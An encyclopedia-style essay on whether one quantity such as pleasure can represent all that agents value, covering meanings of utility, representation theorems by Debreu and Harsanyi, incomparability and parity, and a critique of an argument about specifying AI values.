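# Maximising a single value: whether one quantity such as pleasure can stand for everything agents care about

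## What it means to maximise one value

To maximise a single value is to choose whichever available option makes one quantity as large as possible. The classic example is utilitarianism, the view that one should do whatever produces the most good. Jeremy Bentham, who first set the view out clearly in the eighteenth century, took good to be pleasure minus pain. Similarly, economists describe consumers as maximising a number called utility, governments score projects by net benefit, and engineers train artificial agents to maximise a numerical reward. Yet people seem to care about many things besides pleasure, such as freedom, knowledge and friendship.

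Consider a law that would close every adult's Facebook account. There is some evidence that people would feel slightly better for it. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users before the 2020 US election. They paid a randomly chosen 27 percent to stay off the site for six weeks and the rest to stay off for one. The six-week group ended up 0.060 standard deviations higher on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety. That is a small effect, and it comes from volunteers who took money to leave, which is a different thing from compulsion. But suppose it carried over. The law would then raise pleasure and lower freedom. (Real laws of this kind have so far aimed at minors. Australia has required the major platforms since December 2025 to take reasonable steps to block account holders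 under 16. According to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026), a study of 408 adolescents found more than 85 percent of the under-16s still using the restricted platforms.)

Pleasure and freedom are both *attributes*, meaning features of the world that someone deciding about the law might care about. An attribute has *final value* if it is worth having for its own sake. People will disagree about whether freedom has final value. One official might think that freedom matters only because people enjoy it, in which case the trial has already partly settled the matter. Another might think that a woman whom the law locks out of her account has lost something even if she ends the year more cheerful.

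### Three meanings of "utility"

Both officials could say that they want to maximise utility and mean different things by it. The philosopher John Broome (1999) traces the word's history in *‘Utility’*. In plain English it means usefulness. Bentham narrowed it to an object's tendency to produce benefit, pleasure or happiness, and the economist W. S. Jevons adopted Bentham's definition. Later economists used the word for the good itself rather than the tendency to produce it, and then added a technical meaning.

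In the technical sense, utility is a number that represents preferences. One outcome has more utility for a person than another if and only if she prefers it. If a user would rather keep her account, keeping it has the higher utility for her by definition, whatever it does to her mood. If utility is instead an amount of pleasure, leaving has the higher utility for her if she is typical of the trial. If utility is an amount of *welfare*, meaning how well her life goes for her, the answer depends on what welfare consists in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts theories of welfare into hedonist theories, desire theories and objective-list theories. On a hedonist theory, leaving is again better for her. On a simple desire theory, staying is better, since that is what she wants. An objective-list theory counts goods such as friendship and knowledge alongside pleasure,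 so either choice could be better.

Confusing these meanings causes mistakes, and Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, traces one that has lasted for decades. Economists who study choice under risk define the utility of a gamble as the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its possible results. Numbers that fit a person's preferences in this way are fixed except for their zero point and unit. If *u* fits, so does *au* + *b* for any positive *a*, and nothing else does. Ratios of utility differences are therefore the same whichever of these numbers we use. The mistake is to read them as ratios of benefit, and so to conclude, for example, that one change does a person twice as much good as another.

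Someone can maximise expected utility even if their utility doesn't measure how good things are. Suppose the goodness of a person's day is the number of hours they spend thinking about philosophy. If utility measured goodness, one hour for certain would have to be exactly as good as a coin toss between two hours and none. Many people would find the certain hour better, and they can still maximise expected utility if their utility is a curved function of the good. With *u* = √*w*, where *w* is hours, the certain hour has a utility of 1 and the coin toss has an expected utility of about 0.71.

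It helps to use separate words for utility, pleasure and welfare. A *utility function* gives each outcome one number, which is higher for outcomes that are better or more preferred and need not measure pleasure.

### Outputs, inputs and the rule between them

How many attributes go into an evaluation, how the evaluator combines them, and how many numbers come out are three separate questions. The common complaint against utilitarians and economists that "you can't reduce everything to one number" conflates them.

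A single number, or *scalar*, can be computed from any number of attributes. A utility function has the form *U* = *F*(*a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₙ), where each *a* is the level of one attribute and *F* is the rule that combines them. The output is one number, but *n* may be in the thousands. The emotional index in the Facebook trial is a small example. Allcott and colleagues took three survey answers, reversed the signs on depression and anxiety, and averaged them. A goal with few inputs is *low-dimensional*. Maximising pleasure is the extreme case, with one input and one output, at least if pleasure and pain really are amounts of the same thing.

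A much larger example is the UK government's *The Green Book* (2026), the guidance that departments must follow when they propose significant public spending. Its notion of social value includes prosperity, justice, security, the environment, health and more. Officials price what they can in pounds, discount future costs and benefits, and subtract costs from benefits to get one figure, the net present social value. But ranking options by this figure "by itself is not sufficient to make a decision". Officials must also weigh the effects they could not price, the risks, the cost to public finances, and who gains or loses.

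An evaluator can also leave the scores as a list of numbers, a *vector*, with one entry for each attribute. A vector alone does not determine what to do when one entry rises and another falls. Designers of artificial agents face this problem in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from numerical rewards. They usually solve it with a scalarisation function, which turns the list into one number. *Generalizing Across Multi-Objective Reward Functions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses a weighted sum, in which each reward is multiplied by a weight between 0 and 1 and the weights add up to 1.

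The choice of rule alone can decide the matter. Suppose, with invented scores, that pleasure is at 4 and freedom at 10 without the Facebook law, and that pleasure is at 6 and freedom at 7 with it.

| Rule | Without the law | With the law | Higher-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure only | 4 | 6 | Law |
| Sum | 14 | 13 | No law |
| Product | 40 | 42 | Law |
| Lexical, pleasure first | 4, then 10 | 6, then 7 | Law |
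| Lexical, freedom first | 10, then 4 | 7, then 6 | No law |

A *lexical* rule gives one attribute absolute priority and uses the next only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter, then their second. A weighted sum favours the law once pleasure carries more than 0.6 of the weight. Enough pleasure can make up for having no freedom under a sum, but not under a product, because a zero for either attribute makes the total zero. Two people could therefore agree that the decision needs one number, and on the two attributes that go into it, but vote differently because they combine those attributes differently.

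### Reduction and sacrifice

The *reduction question* asks whether agents' many aims are ultimately one quantity, or can at least be represented by one. The second claim is much weaker. If a person can always say how much freedom she would give up for how much pleasure, a number may well capture her ranking. It doesn't follow that freedom and pleasure are two forms of some third thing, just as bread and haircuts can both have prices without being forms of the same thing.

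The weaker claim can also fail. Suppose that neither keeping the accounts nor closing them is better, but the two are not equally good. Philosophers call such options *incomparable*. Assigning each option a single number cannot represent this, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger than the other.

Computer scientists have a similar dispute. David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued that a scalar reward can represent a wide variety of goals, including weighted combinations of objectives. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) is a reply to them. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses goals that look hard to fit into one reward, such as maximising one reward while keeping others within limits, or taking risk into account.

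The *sacrifice question* asks whether maximising one quantity lowers the others. It need not. Friendship and health make people happier, so anyone out to maximise pleasure has reason to promote both, up to a point. Trouble starts where attributes compete for the same money or time, or where, as with the Facebook law, the very act that raises one lowers the other. An attribute outside the function then has no protection at all, and a strict pleasure-maximiser would trade away any amount of freedom for the smallest net gain in pleasure. A function that includes freedom may give some up as well, but only at a rate that the function itself sets. (Mathematical models of agents with incomplete goals make this precise.)

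How much freedom and happiness conflict is partly an empirical question, and the answer varies from case to case. *Smoking bans, cigarette prices and life satisfaction* (2015) used data from 40 European countries and regions between 1990 and 2011. Higher cigarette prices reduced the life satisfaction of likely smokers, while smoking bans had hardly any relation to well-being overall.

Answering one question does not settle the other. If pleasure alone has final value, the freedom lost under the Facebook law did not matter for its own sake. If freedom has final value too, its loss has to be weighed against the gain, though the law might still be worth passing.

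### A choice, a life, a population

It also matters what the number measures. A utility function for a choice ranks the options open to one agent, who may care about strangers or rainforests as much as about herself. A number for a life measures a person's welfare over her whole life, and adding up her welfare at each moment is only one way to calculate it. Some philosophers think a life that starts badly and improves is better than one that starts well and declines, even if the total of momentary welfare is the same in both.

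A single number for a population has to combine the welfare of different people, and who those people are may vary between outcomes. If two people each have welfare 10 and a third arrives at 4, the total rises from 20 to 24 while the average drops from 10 to 8. A *population axiology* is a ranking of outcomes that may differ in who exists and how many people exist.

Even with a fixed population, there are alternatives to a plain sum of welfare. Broome's *Modern utilitarianism* describes the priority view, which applies a function to each person's welfare before adding the results. The function increases with welfare, but more and more slowly. If it is the square root, for example, welfare levels of 16 and 9 have a higher total than levels of 25 and 1 (7 against 6), even though their plain sum is lower (25 against 26).

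John Rawls objected to treating trade-offs between people like trade-offs within one life. A person may sensibly accept a bad year for the sake of a better decade, since she is the one who gets the decade. When one person loses so that another can gain more, the other's gain does not compensate the loser. Units of wellbeing can obscure this difference. The Green Book defines a "wellbeing year" as a one-point change in life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. Adding these up without weights or discounting makes one point for ten people over one year count the same as one point for one person over ten years.

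### The main positions

Ethical hedonism is the view that only pleasure has positive final value and only displeasure has negative final value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* distinguishes this from psychological hedonism, the claim that only pleasure and pain move people to act. Someone can hold either view without the other. Hedonists disagree about what pleasure is. Some think it is a feeling, and others think it is an attitude a person takes towards her experiences or circumstances.

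*Value monism* is the view that there is one basic kind of final value, and *value pluralism* is the view that there are several. Hedonism about the good is the best-known form of monism, though John Stuart Mill is hard to classify because he ranked some pleasures above others in quality. A monist can accept that friendship and knowledge are good, but must deny that they are good independently of the one basic value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) describes some theories as monist in name only. For example, a theory that calls well-being the only value is not really monist if it defines well-being as a list containing pleasure, health and achievement. Not every pluralist is committed to the view that values are incomparable, and James Griffin denies that this view follows from pluralism.

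*Total utilitarianism* is the view that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of welfare over everyone who ever lives. Broome splits old-fashioned utilitarianism into four principles: (1) we should do what has the best consequences; (2) the goodness of an outcome is its goodness for people and, most utilitarians now add, animals; (3) that goodness is the total of individual welfare; and (4) welfare is pleasure minus pain. Ranking outcomes by total welfare requires only the second and third. A total utilitarian can therefore reject hedonism and hold that each life's welfare has many ingredients. The most famous objection to the total view, the repugnant conclusion, would trouble that person as much as a hedonist, because it concerns adding up welfare across lives.

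### What the evidence can and cannot show

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms acts as if maximising the expected value of some number. Kenneth Arrow recognised early that this implies little about ethics. He pointed out that if we square every number on their scale, we can describe the same behaviour as maximising the expected value of the new numbers' square roots. The original scale is more convenient, but the proof doesn't make it a measure of how well anyone's life goes. The proof also doesn't show whether real agents obey the axioms or ought to.

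Philosophical arguments work in much the same way, with less notation. A valid argument shows which beliefs cannot all be true, and the reader must decide which to give up. Thought experiments supply many of those beliefs by holding everything fixed except the feature in dispute. Their weakness is that readers must often judge cases involving machines nobody has built or populations too large to imagine.

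Surveys record what people judge to be good, which is not the same as what is good. They can still refute a claim that everyone shares some intuition, or that people care about pleasure alone. Experiments like the Facebook trial measure effects only on what the researchers chose to ask about. Allcott and colleagues analysed three questions about mood, so their result does not show how much the freedom to log in is worth.

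Mathematical models of agents show what maximising a given goal would lead to, under stated assumptions about what the agent can control and which resources are scarce. Observing a trained AI system tests whether something similar happens in practice, though only for that system and its training. We can learn far more from both methods about what maximising one value would sacrifice than about whether pleasure is the only final good, because the fact that an agent pursues only its reward is no evidence that the reward is worth having.

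## Theorems on expressing many aims as one number

Whether one number can represent an agent's many aims is partly a mathematical question, and economists answered much of it in the 1940s and 1950s. The answer depends on the structure of the agent's ranking, and hardly at all on what the agent ranks or how many things it cares about.

### Ranking outcomes

A ranking is *complete* if, for any two options, it places one above the other or ranks them equally. It is *transitive* if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is at least as good as C. A utility function can represent a ranking only if the ranking has both properties, because the ordering of numbers has both. For example, no utility function can represent the preferences of someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, since it would have to satisfy *u*(A) > *u*(B) > *u*(C) > *u*(A), which is impossible.

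If we can write the options in a list, even an endless one, completeness and transitivity are enough to let us rank them all with numbers. We go down the list and give each option a number. An option exactly as good as an earlier one gets the same number. Any other option gets a new number above, below or between those already in use, depending on where it ranks, and we can always find one because there is another number between any two.

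Attributes such as pleasure may vary continuously, however, and then there are too many options to list. Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that when each option is a combination of attribute levels, a complete and transitive ranking has a utility function if it also meets a third condition, *continuity*. Roughly, a continuous ranking has no sudden jumps. If every option in a sequence is at least as good as B, and the sequence converges to A, then A is also at least as good as B (and likewise for "at most as good").

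Debreu's conditions don't limit the number of attributes or require a common unit for them. If a person can rank every combination of freedom, friendship and knowledge, and her ranking has no jumps, a utility function can represent it by giving each combination a number. These numbers are only *ordinal*. Doubling or cubing all of them preserves the ranking, so the size of the gap between two of them has no meaning.

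A lexical ranking breaks the third condition. Suppose an official ranks outcomes by pleasure and uses freedom only to break ties, and each attribute can take any real number as its level. Her ranking is complete and transitive. Let (5, 10) stand for pleasure at 5 and freedom at 10. She ranks (5.1, 0), (5.01, 0), (5.001, 0) and so on above (5, 10), but she ranks their limit, (5, 0), below (5, 10).

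This alone does not prove that she lacks a utility function, because Debreu's conditions are sufficient and a ranking with jumps can sometimes have one. Dean, in *Utility Maximization 2*, a set of lecture slides on microeconomics, gives a direct proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose she has a utility function *u*. At every pleasure level *a*, more freedom is better, so *u*(*a*, 2) > *u*(*a*, 1). These two numbers mark the ends of an interval on the number line.
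2. Take any higher pleasure level *b*. Because pleasure has priority, *u*(*b*, 1) > *u*(*a*, 2). The interval for *b* therefore lies wholly above the interval for *a*, and no two intervals overlap.
3. Every interval contains a fraction. Choose one fraction from each. Since the intervals don't overlap, different pleasure levels get different fractions.
4. Every real number now has a fraction of its own. But we can put the fractions in a list, and Georg Cantor proved that we can't do this with the real numbers. So there is no such *u*.

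An agent can therefore have a definite answer to every choice and still have no utility function. This matters little in practice, because the proof needs pleasure to vary continuously. If pleasure comes in whole units and freedom runs from 0 to 10, then 11 × pleasure + freedom represents the official's ranking, since one more unit of pleasure adds 11 and a fall in freedom subtracts at most 10. A computer that stores bounded levels to a few decimal places could follow a lexical rule by maximising a similar weighted sum.

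The result also depends on which numbers we allow. The philosopher Davide Rizza studies utility functions whose values lie outside the real numbers. Suppose ε is greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. Then pleasure + ε × freedom gives the lexical order, since no finite amount of freedom, once multiplied by ε, can make up for a real-valued difference in pleasure.

### Ranking gambles

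John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern got more out of a ranking by including *prospects*, which give each possible outcome a probability. The philosophers Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, list four axioms for such a ranking:

- **Completeness:** of any two prospects, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- **Transitivity:** as before, but for prospects.
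- **Independence:** if one prospect is better than another, adding the same chance of a third prospect to both does not change which is better.
- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between them is worse than B.

Suppose a student ranks a career in law above teaching, and teaching above unemployment. Let law have a utility of 1 and unemployment a utility of 0. The axioms imply that there is some chance of law at which she is indifferent between teaching for certain and a gamble between law and unemployment. If that chance is 0.7, the utility of teaching is 0.7.

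If she faces a coin toss between law and teaching, we can replace teaching with the gamble she finds equally good. She then has a 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85 chance of law, and is otherwise unemployed. So the coin toss has a utility of 0.85, the average of the utilities of law (1) and teaching (0.7). We can derive the expected-utility formula just by swapping equally good prospects and multiplying probabilities.

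Like any utility, the 0.7 need not measure pleasure and can depend on many things. The student might rate teaching so highly because she would enjoy it, because she thinks children need good teachers, or because she hates to gamble with her future, and nobody can tell which from the number.

The continuity axiom rules out giving one aim absolute priority over another. If no amount of pleasure could make up for any loss of freedom, the student would have to refuse every gamble that risked a little freedom for a lot of pleasure, however small the risk. Few people behave this way, and even someone who says that nothing could outweigh her life will cross a road to buy an ice cream. The other axioms are open to doubt too. In experiments, many people violate at least one of the four, and decision theorists have developed rival theories, mostly by weakening the independence axiom.

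### Harsanyi's theorem

So far the number has ranked options for one agent. Bentham and Mill wanted to add up welfare across people, but neither gave much of an argument for adding. The economist John Harsanyi supplied one in 1955. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out its premises for a fixed group of people:

1. For each person, the ranking of prospects by how good they are for that person obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
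2. The ranking of prospects by how good they are overall obeys the axioms as well.
3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall. (Economists call this the *ex ante Pareto* principle, since it compares prospects before anyone knows how they will turn out.)

It follows that one prospect is better overall than another exactly when it has the higher sum of expected utilities, once we have picked a suitable scale for each person. (Groups whose membership can change raise further problems, which have impossibility theorems of their own.)

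Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use an example with two people and some fruit to show why utilities are added. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least, so for each of them a banana has a utility of 1 and a coconut 0. Suppose an apple has a utility of 0.6 for Ann and a strawberry 0.8 for Bob. Let *x* be the overall value of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, on a scale where a banana each scores 1 and a coconut each scores 0. Suppose also that a banana for one of them and a coconut for the other scores 0.5, whoever gets the banana.

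An apple is exactly as good for Ann as a 0.6 chance of a banana. If Bob gets a coconut either way, the apple and the gamble are equally good overall by the Pareto principle, so an apple for Ann and a coconut for Bob score 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. By the same reasoning, a strawberry for Bob and a coconut for Ann score 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

Now suppose we can hand out the fruit by either of two coin tosses. In the joint toss, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob his strawberry, while tails gives both of them coconuts. In the split toss, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob a coconut, while tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob his strawberry. In both tosses, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. The tosses are therefore equally good for each of them and, by the Pareto principle, equally good overall. The joint toss scores half of *x*, and the split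 toss scores half of 0.3 plus half of 0.4, so *x* must be 0.7, the sum of 0.3 and 0.4.

Anyone who wants to resist adding can reject the third premise. The split toss is certain to leave one person with a coconut while the other gets something nice, whereas the joint toss treats them much more alike. Someone who thinks equality matters for its own sake can therefore say that the joint toss is better, although it is no better for Ann or for Bob. Greaves counts this as a principled reason for rejecting the premise.

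In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond questioned the second premise instead. If a hospital has one kidney and two patients with equal claims to it, tossing a coin seems fairer than giving it to one of them outright. But if the two outcomes are equally good, the expected utility axioms imply that tossing a coin is exactly as good as choosing a patient outright.

The Pareto principle also makes overall goodness depend only on what is good for individuals. Harsanyi intended this, and wrote that the principle left no room for "impersonal cultural values". If a rainforest has final value apart from anyone's welfare, the theorem doesn't apply. The theorem can't help to show that all values reduce to welfare, because Harsanyi assumes that nothing else counts. However, it allows what is good for a person to be pleasure alone or twenty different things.

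### Whether the sum is a sum of welfare

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark accepted the mathematics of Harsanyi's theorem but asked what its utility numbers measure. The theorem allows utility to equal welfare or to be, for example, the square root of welfare. Suppose two people each have a welfare of 5 in one outcome, while in another, one has 10 and the other has 0. If utility equals welfare, the two outcomes are equally good, as utilitarians hold. If utility is the square root of welfare, the equal outcome is better, as the priority view holds.

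Even so, the theorem connects the question of whether risk to a person's welfare is bad for her with the question of whether inequality between people is bad. If utility is the square root of welfare, a certain welfare of 5 is better for a person than a coin toss between 10 and 0. If utility equals welfare, the two are equally good for her. So if it is better for each of us to play safe with our own welfare, it is also worse to distribute the same total unequally, and if it isn't, inequality does no harm in itself.

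Sen called the result "primarily a representation theorem". According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018), economists who already disliked utilitarianism tended to accept his criticism without examining it further, while those who used utilitarian methods did little to answer it. Harsanyi did respond, but he treated Sen's distinction between utility and welfare as an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation" for people who were really utilitarians. That is mistaken, because defenders of the priority view substantively disagree with utilitarians about inequality.

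One better reply tries to close the gap by adding the premise that a prospect is better for someone exactly when it has more expected welfare. Utility must then rise linearly with welfare, so Harsanyi's sum is a sum of welfare. But the premise also implies that it is no worse for a person to stake all her welfare on an even chance of double or nothing than to keep what she has. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest some indirect support for the premise. Given Harsanyi's premises and impartiality between people, the correct attitude to risk must be the same for everyone, and risk neutrality stands out as the symmetrical attitude. This support seems thin, because the fact that everyone must share one attitude to risk gives little reason to think that attitude is neutrality.

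Broome and Greaves instead doubt that "twice as much welfare" had a definite meaning to begin with. A box "twice the size" of another could have twice the height, surface area or volume, and until we choose one, there is no fact about which is meant. Greaves argues that the early utilitarians' word "welfare" likewise did not specify one scale, so Harsanyi was free to make it precise using gambles. On this view, Sen's objection is a dispute about words. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, conceded that Broome and the philosopher Mathias Risse had pointed to a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he still found their proposal inadequate as a defence of Harsanyi.

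The disagreement is about whether we can measure welfare without using gambles. Several methods might do this, but each depends on an extra assumption. Health economists ask how many years in poor health are as good as one year in good health. If the answer is four, a year in poor health scores a quarter. This assumes that welfare adds up over time, so an extra year can't be worth less to someone who has already lived eighty. A hedonist might count the smallest differences in pleasure that a person can notice. This assumes that each step is worth the same in everybody, so people who notice finer differences are counted as gaining more from the same pay rise.

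A more general method is to compare changes directly. Most people would agree, without having to imagine a gamble, that curing someone's blindness improves her life more than curing her cold does. If we can make enough of these judgements, they give Sen his independent measure, and whether it matches Harsanyi's utilities is a substantive question. But judgements as coarse as this one fit many different scales, which supports Greaves's position.

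Even if utility tracks welfare, the weight given to each person's utility still has to be fixed. The fruit example needed an extra assumption that a banana for Ann counted as much as one for Bob. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk get equal weights from a further principle, that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of welfare. Mongin (1994) proved a version of the theorem that covers every set of utility functions people might have, rather than one fixed set. This makes it easier to compare with other derivations of utilitarianism, though he thought several questions of interpretation remained open. Harsanyi's argument strongly supports adding up some quantity across people, but it gives much weaker support for the claim that this quantity is welfare, and none for the claim that it is pleasure.

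### Careers that resist ranking

Debreu, von Neumann and Morgenstern, and Harsanyi all assume completeness. The best-known argument against it starts with the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist.

Suppose a graduate could earn £60,000 a year as a lawyer or £35,000 as a clarinettist, and after long thought she finds that neither career is better for her. If the two were equally good, any improvement to one would make it the better choice. For example, if she were choosing between two law firms that were alike in every way that matters, an extra £500 a year would settle it. But raising the lawyer's pay to £60,500 improves the legal career without seeming to make it better than the musical one. So the two careers were not equally good.

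Ruth Chang named this the *small-improvement argument*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives its general form. Let A be the law, A+ the law with the extra £500, and B the clarinet.

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A and B are not equally good, and neither is better.

No utility function can satisfy all three premises. The first implies that *u*(A) = *u*(B), and the second that *u*(A+) > *u*(A). Together they imply that *u*(A+) > *u*(B), which contradicts the third. Options like these are incomparable, or "incommensurable", as many philosophers say. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* points out that we can't give such options even ordinal numbers.

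The argument is valid, so its critics attack the premises. Some think one career is better and the graduate just doesn't know which. This must be right about many real decisions, since nobody knows at 22 how a legal career will turn out. But Derek Parfit thought some comparisons would remain imprecise even if we knew all the facts. Other critics think it follows from the logic of comparative words that, of any two things, one is at least as good as the other. But it would be surprising if the grammar of comparative words determined how two lives compare in value.

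### Parity and vagueness

Chang accepts the argument but denies that the comparison has failed. She thinks that "better", "worse" and "equally good" leave out a fourth relation, which she calls being *on a par*. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative than the other, and they worked in such different fields that it would be odd to call them exactly equal.

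To show that we can compare Mozart and Michelangelo in creativity, Chang imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone hopeless. Mozart is clearly more creative than the hopeless sculptor, so those two are comparable. Each step back up the series makes the sculptor only slightly more creative, and Chang argues that a small difference in one respect can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. So Mozart is comparable to every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

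The pattern resembles the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing enough grains leaves no sand. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that Chang's argument relies on the vagueness of "is comparable with" in the same way. Whoever is right, parity does not make it possible to express the graduate's aims as one number, because a utility function cannot represent a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Parity matters more for whether she can choose rationally between her careers.

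Broome explains the career example by treating "better" as vague, which lets him keep completeness without adding a fourth relation. It can be indeterminate whether a man is bald, even if we know exactly how many hairs he has. Similarly, on Broome's view, it is indeterminate whether the law is better than the clarinet, and adding £500 leaves it indeterminate. The first and third premises of the small-improvement argument are then neither true nor false, and we think they are true because they are not false.

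Broome also argued that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability. His argument rests on what he calls the *collapsing principle*: if it is false that Y is better than X, but not false that X is better than Y, then X is better than Y. Suppose the law and the clarinet were truly incomparable over some range of legal salaries. Because "better" is vague, there would be some salaries just above that range at which it is indeterminate whether the law is better. At those salaries, it is false that the clarinet is better. By the principle, the law is therefore better, which contradicts the indeterminacy. Since "better" is undeniably vague, Broome concluded that we should give up incomparability.

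The principle has counterexamples, one of which Broome has accepted. A traveller thinks that any large country is a better holiday destination than any country that is not large, and has no other preferences. China is large, Ireland is not, and France is a borderline case. It is false that Ireland is better than France, and not false that France is better than Ireland, so the principle implies that France is better, and therefore large. The same reasoning applied to France and China implies that France is not large. Broome replies that the case is highly contrived and that the principle may hold for more natural comparisons.

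He has another argument that does not need the principle. Suppose that on Monday the graduate turns down law at £60,500 and takes up the clarinet, and on Friday she gives up the clarinet for law at £60,000. If the careers are truly incomparable, neither choice was a mistake, yet she has ended up with less than she could have had. If "better" is merely vague, she made a mistake on one of the two days. However we make the word precise, either law at £60,500 is better than the clarinet and she was wrong on Monday, or the clarinet is better than law at £60,000 and she was wrong on Friday. This is an advantage of the vagueness view, but a defender of incomparability could reply that her plan as a whole was a mistake even though neither choice was.

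Chang replies to Broome that hard choices can't be cases of vagueness, because vagueness is too easy to resolve. If we need to know whether a borderline man counts as bald, perhaps for a drug trial, we can stipulate a number of hairs and no question remains. But the graduate can't settle how to spend her life by stipulating what "better career" will mean. This does seem to capture what hard choices are like, though it may show only that more is at stake in applying "better" than in applying "bald". The vagueness view partly supports representing an agent's aims with a single number, since it implies that some complete ranking is always correct, though it is indeterminate which one.

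### Many utility functions instead of one

Robert Aumann began work on expected utility without completeness in 1962, and Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved the general result in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (2004). If an agent's ranking of prospects obeys the standard axioms apart from completeness, a set of utility functions can still represent it. One prospect is at least as good as another exactly when it has at least as much expected utility on every function in the set. If functions in the set rank two prospects in opposite orders, the prospects are incomparable.

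Suppose two functions represent the graduate's preferences, one of which gives more weight to money and the other to music. The scores are invented.

| Option | Money-weighted | Music-weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Law at £60,000 | 60 | 40 |
| Law at £60,500 | 61 | 41 |
| Clarinet | 50 | 70 |
| Teaching | 54 | 54 |
| Coin toss between clarinet and law at £60,000 | 55 | 55 |

The better-paid legal job beats the worse-paid one in both columns, but neither legal job beats the clarinet in both, and the clarinet doesn't beat either legal job in both. The small-improvement pattern is therefore consistent. Less expectedly, a coin toss between the law and the clarinet is better than teaching, even though neither is better than teaching on its own.

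The same set of utility functions fits Broome's view, if each function is one way of making "better" precise. It can also describe a group, with one function for each member, so that the ranking includes only the comparisons everyone agrees on. Harsanyi got from this kind of unanimity to a complete ranking only because he assumed that the overall ranking was complete. Without this assumption, a weaker version of his theorem still holds, with sets of utility functions in place of single ones.

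An agent with incomplete preferences can also maximise one number without choosing an option it ranks as worse. Adding the two columns gives 100 for the law at £60,000, 102 for the law at £60,500, 108 for teaching, 110 for the coin toss and 120 for the clarinet. Whenever the graduate ranks one option above another, its total is higher. But the clarinet also has a higher total than the law, although she ranks neither above the other. Ranking the options by their totals therefore gives a *completion* of her preferences, which keeps every comparison she makes and adds some that she doesn't. Giving the music column less weight produces another completion, which may put the law first.

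### From "no common measure" to "no ranking"

Austin Spizzirri (2026) draws a much stronger conclusion in *The Specification Trap*, which discusses how to give AI systems human values. Spizzirri starts from the political philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that liberty, equality and other basic values conflict and have no common measure. If Berlin is right, Spizzirri argues, no consistent utility function can represent human values completely, because a utility function puts all outcomes in a single order and "value pluralism denies that such an ordering exists".

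But one thing can be better than another even if the two share no unit of value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on value pluralism credits Chang with this distinction between lacking a common measure and lacking a ranking. Bernard Williams thought it baseless to assume that we can weigh two considerations only if both are instances of a third. For example, a town's councillors can judge that repairing a beautiful old bridge is worth £200 without any unit that measures both beauty and money. James Griffin similarly held that we can place different goods on one scale, according to how much they are worth to a life, without supposing that they all contain a single super-value.

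Debreu's theorem supports Williams and Griffin here, because we construct the number from a ranking that already exists. If the town council could rank every combination of bridges and budgets completely, transitively and without jumps, it would have a utility function, even though beauty and money had no common measure beforehand.

Spizzirri also observes that some conflicts can't be resolved without sacrificing something important. An online platform, for example, can't weigh free expression against users' safety without some loss to one or the other. But this doesn't rule out a ranking either, because the better of two options can still involve a real loss, and people often regret what they gave up for it.

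The argument therefore needs the further premise that some options are incomparable. Berlin seems to have believed that some conflicts have no reasoned resolution, and the small-improvement argument is a good reason to agree with him, unless Broome is right about vagueness. With this premise added, no single utility function can represent human values completely. But Spizzirri's broader claim that no consistent formal object can do so still does not follow, because a set of utility functions is a consistent formal object and represents incomparable options as incomparable.

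Spizzirri anticipates something like this reply, arguing that a system can keep several objectives separate, but when it acts it must weight them, choose arbitrarily or ask a human every time. This is a fair description of the options, though choosing arbitrarily is less bad than it sounds. If the law and the clarinet really are incomparable, a graduate who tosses a coin between them does nothing contrary to her values. A series of such choices can still leave her worse off, as when she swapped careers twice and lost £500 a year. She can avoid this by settling on one completion and sticking to it, but her values don't determine which completion to choose. When a company builds a system that acts for millions of people, someone at the company therefore decides questions that those people's values left open.

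Spizzirri mainly worries about specifications that nobody can revise once a system is running. This worry doesn't depend on incomparability, because a complete ranking can also go out of date.

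## Arguments over whether pleasure is the only final good

A utility function can rank someone's options without showing why any of them is good. A hedonist and a pluralist might rank every option in the same order and still disagree about why the options are good. The hedonist thinks a friendship is good only for the pleasure in it and the pleasure it leads to, while the pluralist thinks it is also good in itself.

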